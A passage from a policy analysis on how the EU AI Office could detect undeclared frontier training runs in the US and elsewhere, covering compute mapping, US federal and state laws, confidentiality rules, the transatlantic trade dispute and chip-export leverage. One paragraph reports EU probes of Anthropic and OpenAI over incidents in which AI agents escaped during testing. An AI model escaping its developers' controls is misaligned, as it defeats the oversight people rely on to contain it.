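The Office could start by keeping a map of large clusters and their owners, as Erben and colleagues propose. Much of the work is already public. Some of the satellite images that Epoch AI uses come free from the Union's Copernicus programme, and companies often announce their purchases. In early 2024, for example, Meta said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. The map could also include countries unlikely to help the Office. Epoch AI, for instance, published a report on a Huawei data centre in China in November 2026.

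The Office could then compare the map with the notifications it has received. If a company that sells models in the Union has used 100,000 chips for a year without notifying a new model, the Office could use an Article 91 request to ask why. The company may have a good explanation, such as a large number of customers, but a request based on outside evidence is harder to evade than a general question.

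To find an undeclared run, the Office would need access abroad. In the Texas case, it could see the cloud firm's building, estimate its capacity and perhaps read in the press that the Californian company was a customer. It could not distinguish the company's 90-day run from other work at the site without the cloud firm's records or a meter on the premises. Unless an employee spoke up, the Office would probably first learn of the model when the company began selling it in Paris.

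## Which governments would have to help, and do they?

The AI Office mainly needs help from the United States, where about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is. No agreement obliges the US government to share information about training runs, and in 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs over the Union's digital laws. California collects some reports from developers of the largest models, and New York will do so from January 2027, but the Commission has no right to see them.

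### What the Union would need from a host state

In the Texas case, the AI Office would want to know whether a large run was planned or under way. It would also want the cloud firm's records of chips and hours, permission to visit the data centre, and help collecting a fine if the developer broke the law.

| Help needed | Closest existing arrangement with the United States | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
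| Notice of large runs | None between the governments | The Office depends on the developer's own notification |
| Records held by cloud firms | An American law under which courts can order evidence for foreign proceedings | A judge may refuse |
| Access to data centres | The EU-US agreement on mutual legal assistance | It covers criminal cases, and the AI Act's fines on model developers are not criminal |
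| Collecting fines | None for regulatory fines | American courts generally refuse to enforce them |

American courts look like the best route to the records. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1782, a federal court can order a company in its district to produce documents for a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the section covered the Commission's competition cases, because the Commission makes decisions that the Union's courts can review. The proceeding doesn't need to have begun, but it must be within "reasonable contemplation". The Commission has a similar role under the AI Act, so it could plausibly ask a court in Texas for the cloud firm's billing records.

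In that case, however, AMD did not get the Intel documents it wanted to support its complaint in Brussels. The Commission told the Supreme Court it did not want such help, and the lower court then turned AMD down. A judge would probably be more receptive to a request from the Commission itself, although the American government could oppose it. The law would help little in a search for undeclared runs, because the court would ask which proceeding the documents were for.

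Competition law offers another precedent. Under a 1991 agreement, the European and American authorities tell each other about cases that affect the other side, but they need a company's consent to exchange its confidential information. Merging companies often consent because they want both authorities to finish their reviews quickly. A developer waiting to release a model in Europe might agree for the same reason.

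### The federal government

The United States has had no general federal duty to report large training runs since Trump revoked his predecessor's order in January 2025. Congress has not replaced that duty. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states are moving ahead with AI regulation without comprehensive federal legislation.

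The Trump administration has favoured voluntary commitments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Signatories are expected to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) during training and after release, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An internal team checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a board committee receives both sets of reports. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

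The accord gives Washington no list of training runs to share, but it should produce useful documents. If an auditor reports on how OpenAI monitored a model during training, the Commission could ask OpenAI for that report under Article 91, provided it was necessary to assess compliance with the Act. The accord is less likely to produce independent compute figures, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own a large share of the world's AI chips, have not signed it.

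The AI Office's closest US federal counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so it may learn about an unreleased model before the Office does. But its mandate makes it an awkward partner, because the department told it in June 2025, when it gave the centre its present name, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The administration can also make the Office's work harder, and may have done so through the export control orders that The New Indian Express linked to the Office's delayed access to Mythos.

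A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of several bills before Congress that deal with large models, in the House in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, but did not release the full text. The bill does not seem to address advance notice of training runs.

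The Next Web reports that another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Californian company's run might fall below this threshold, since its rented chips cost about $86 million. As described, the bill concerns control over a finished model and would not create a record of training runs.

The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for a federal AI law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that members of both parties support compulsory risk rules for the most advanced models, but describes the scope and timing of any legislation as uncertain. Trump could veto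 a bill, and neither majority is close to the two thirds needed to override him. A law requiring reports on training runs would help Brussels only if it also let American officials share them.

### What the states collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the Union's.

| Law | Developers covered | Main reports to an authority | Advance notice of a run? |
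|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with models above 10^25 FLOP on the Union market or, in the Commission's view, planned for it | Notification with estimated compute, and reports of serious incidents | Usually, if the developer plans a Union release |
| California SB 53 | Those that train models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | No |
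| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Those above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Registration of the developer, and safety incidents within 72 hours | No |

The Californian company's run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold of 10^26, so the EU would know more about it than the state government would. Few models had passed that threshold when California adopted its law in September 2025, but if Epoch AI's projection of about 30 by the start of 2027 is right, the state laws will soon cover most leading models. Illinois lawmakers have also addressed advanced models in SB 315.

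California receives information that the Union largely lacks. A developer above the revenue threshold must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks it has assessed from using its own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal that a powerful model exists which the company has not released and may never sell, but they need not state how much computation the model took, or where and when the developer trained it.

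California probably can't send the European Commission the incident reports that AI developers file under SB 53. The law lets state authorities share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign regulators, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. A developer can still give the Commission a copy, and the Commission could request one under Article 91 of the AI Act if the contents were relevant to the developer's duties under the Act. Anyone can read the safety frameworks and release reports that California requires developers to publish.

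A formal agreement with California would also be legally delicate. The US Constitution forbids states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, although states sign many informal memoranda with them on subjects such as climate policy. The Trump administration is already hostile to state AI laws and in December 2025 told a Justice Department task force to challenge them. An arrangement to send reports to Brussels would be an obvious target.

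That hostility extends to Republican states. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed in the state senate, but its sponsor plans to reintroduce it, Keith reports. A House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

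### What the AI Office may share in return

Foreign authorities that give the AI Office information will expect something in return, and Article 78 of the AI Act limits what the Office can offer. It requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and other confidential business information. This would normally cover a developer's training compute, its number of chips and the name of its cloud provider, if the company has kept them secret.

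As an exception, Article 78(5) allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the Union where this is necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. The Commission must first have a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. No such arrangement for general-purpose models appears to exist with the United States. It is also unclear which American body would qualify, because the federal standards centre tests models but does not regulate them.

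The Commission made this kind of arrangement for medicines in 2017, when it and the European Medicines Agency signed a confidentiality commitment with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The commitment allowed the FDA to share full reports on its inspections of medicine factories, including trade secrets. Both sides had inspectors and wanted to avoid visiting the same factories twice. Only the Union has a notification system for training runs, so the US government has much less to offer and less duplication to avoid.

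Article 78(2) also allows the authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their tasks, and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. American officials might want to use the notifications to enforce export controls against Chinese companies. The Commission would find it hard to justify sharing them for that, and developers would probably be less candid if it did.

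The Office can share a good deal without such an arrangement. It could publish the number of notifications it has received and give the sizes of the runs in broad ranges, as long as nobody could identify a particular developer from the figures. It can also discuss a company's figures with a foreign authority if the company agrees.

### The dispute over the Union's digital laws

The transatlantic dispute has so far mostly concerned the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. In July 2026 American lawmakers urged Trump to investigate the two older laws under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026). Section 301 lets the United States respond to foreign practices it considers unfair, including with tariffs.

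On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Of this, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct users to cheaper offers, according to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*. The next day Trump said he would "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation and expected to impose a substantial tariff. He also said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*.

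The investigation did not follow immediately. On 22 November, Politico reported that the US Trade Representative was preparing to investigate digital rules in the Union, South Korea and Australia, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. Six days later, Townhall's opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to open the investigation formally.

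In between, on 25 November, the Trade Representative proposed tariffs on the Union and 13 other economies, based on findings about excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital rules (USTR, 2026). European goods would face tariffs of up to 15 per cent, or 20 per cent if Washington considered consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Hearings are due to begin on 25 January 2027.

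The United States could still use the higher rate to put pressure on the Union over its digital laws. In the 2025 trade deal, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and Washington could argue that the Union had not kept this promise. The Union exported goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024. An additional five percentage points of duty on all of them would add up to roughly €27 billion a year, though exemptions would reduce the sum and American importers would pay the duty. By comparison, the maximum fine for the Californian company is €60 million.

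The Commission rejects the American accusations. EU officials have repeatedly said the digital laws do not target American companies, and Virkkunen defended the Google decision, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*. On the November tariffs, a Commission spokesman denied that Europe was a source of structural overcapacity and said he expected Washington to respect the 15 per cent ceiling in the trade deal (Frankl, 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*).

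### Has the pressure affected the AI Act?

There is little evidence that American pressure has slowed enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, a month after Trump's threat. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents involving their agents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and it sent them further questions in November. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

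If the Commission goes ahead with proceedings so soon after the latest tariff proposal, that would suggest the threats have not stopped it. Bloomberg expects the proceedings to raise tensions with Washington. They could also matter for training runs. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would be a step towards enforcing the Act against models still in development.

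However, requests and investigations carry little political risk compared with a large fine or the withdrawal of a popular model. The effect of political pressure is also hardest to see in cases the Commission decides not to open. For example, the Commission has not published the list of models with systemic risk. The reason might be caution towards Washington, but there are more ordinary explanations, including the transitional period for older models.

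Legal doubt also explains some of the caution. In October a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the Union market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official was responding to lawyers' doubts about whether the Act covers such models. The article does not link the statement to the trade dispute.

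The next few weeks should provide better evidence. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Six months will have passed on 2 February 2027, a week after the tariff hearings open.

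### Britain, the institutes' network and China

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the best-informed public authorities on advanced models because developers often let it test them before release. It has no statutory power to demand access, so it has a strong reason to keep developers' secrets. If it told the AI Office about an unreleased model without the developer's agreement, it could hardly expect access to the next one. It also doesn't need to know a model's training compute to test what the model can do.

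The AI Office and the British and American institutes belong to an international network set up in November 2024. Its other members include Japan, Canada and Singapore. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. This could help the Office evaluate a model, but members have no duty to tell one another about particular models or training runs.

China has the second-largest computing capacity and is even less likely to help. Developers there must register public chatbots with the authorities, but foreign regulators get no information from this. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without the government's approval. A Chinese developer that received an Article 91 request for its training logs could therefore say it needed Beijing's permission.

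The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. The Union is not a party to this arrangement. An incident channel is for warnings after something has gone wrong, and nothing announced suggests that the two governments will exchange details of training runs. China has also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries had signed up by July, but The Next Web describes it as short on specifics.

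### Mutual recognition of reports

Under mutual recognition, an authority accepts a report that a company has already filed with a foreign authority. A developer could describe a model once and send the same document to the EU, California and New York. This would save developers work, and the Commission could tell the US government that it was reducing the burden on American companies. California's SB 53 already applies the idea within the United States by letting the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own.

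The main weakness of recognition is that no American report contains what the AI Office needs. California could accept a European notification as evidence that a run took place, but it has no comparable document to send back. For runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, there would usually be no state report. Recognition would reduce paperwork without giving the Commission new information, unless an American legislature first required developers to report their runs.

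A more modest start would be a shared form that developers could fill in voluntarily. It could ask for the estimated compute, the training dates and the name of the compute provider. The Commission could introduce it without a treaty, and American authorities could adopt it later if Congress or a state gave them a reason to.

### A task force for computing power

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. Its members examine one another's laws and how well those laws work, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks are more cautious about doing business with listed countries, so governments have a financial reason to improve.

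A similar body for computing power could require cloud firms to identify large customers and keep records of their chip use. In 2023 Robert Trager and other researchers drew on the same example to propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Countries that didn't meet its standards would face restrictions on trade in AI products and chips, which would give those with ambitions in AI a strong incentive to join.

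The United States would have a reason to join too. Egan and Heim argue that consistent international standards would make American cloud firms less likely to lose customers to less strict competitors.

The United States government does not require data centres in the country to check who their customers are. The lists kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) matter because the United States and Europe both apply its standards and together control much of international banking. A similar body for computing power would cover only a minority of the world's capacity without the United States, and the Union could not credibly threaten to cut off American data centres from chips. The process would also be slow, since the FATF now reviews its members only about every six years.

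Even a successful body of this kind might not tell the AI Office about particular runs. The FATF checks whether countries have suitable systems, but it does not pass on information about bank customers. National financial intelligence units do that through a separate network, the Egmont Group. The AI Office would need a similar network for cloud records, with confidentiality rules that satisfy Article 78.

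### An agreement tied to chip exports

The strongest incentive is access to American chips, which most countries depend on for AI. Washington could require buyers' data centres to identify their customers and report large runs as a condition of sale. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, suggested in 2023 that the United States should sell its most advanced chips only to buyers that accept minimum standards, as Egan and Heim note.

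The 2025 trade deal contains the beginnings of such an arrangement. The Union said it intended to buy American AI chips worth at least $40 billion and to align its technology security requirements with those of the United States. In return, Washington said it would try to make these exports easier. Neither commitment mentions training runs, but customer identification could be one of the security requirements.

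The Union could then ask American authorities to let cloud firms confirm how many chip-hours were used to train a model notified to the Commission. In exchange, data centres in the Union would check for the Chinese customers that worry the American government. Both sides would get information they currently lack, and the developer would already have disclosed the run. Article 78 would matter less here, because the confidential records would go mainly to the Commission.

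Export conditions apply to chips that leave the United States, but most large training runs take place on chips that stay there. The US government can impose customer checks on European data centres without giving the EU anything in return, and it has begun to do so with its export rule of November 2026. Congress may go further before the end of the year. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push for stricter export controls, but it is aimed at sales to China, not at the oversight of training.

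The Union has some leverage of its own, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Union could not use this leverage without the Dutch government, which licenses the machines' export. Withholding them would also reduce the supply of chips that Europe wants to buy, and it would be a disproportionate way to obtain a cloud firm's billing records.
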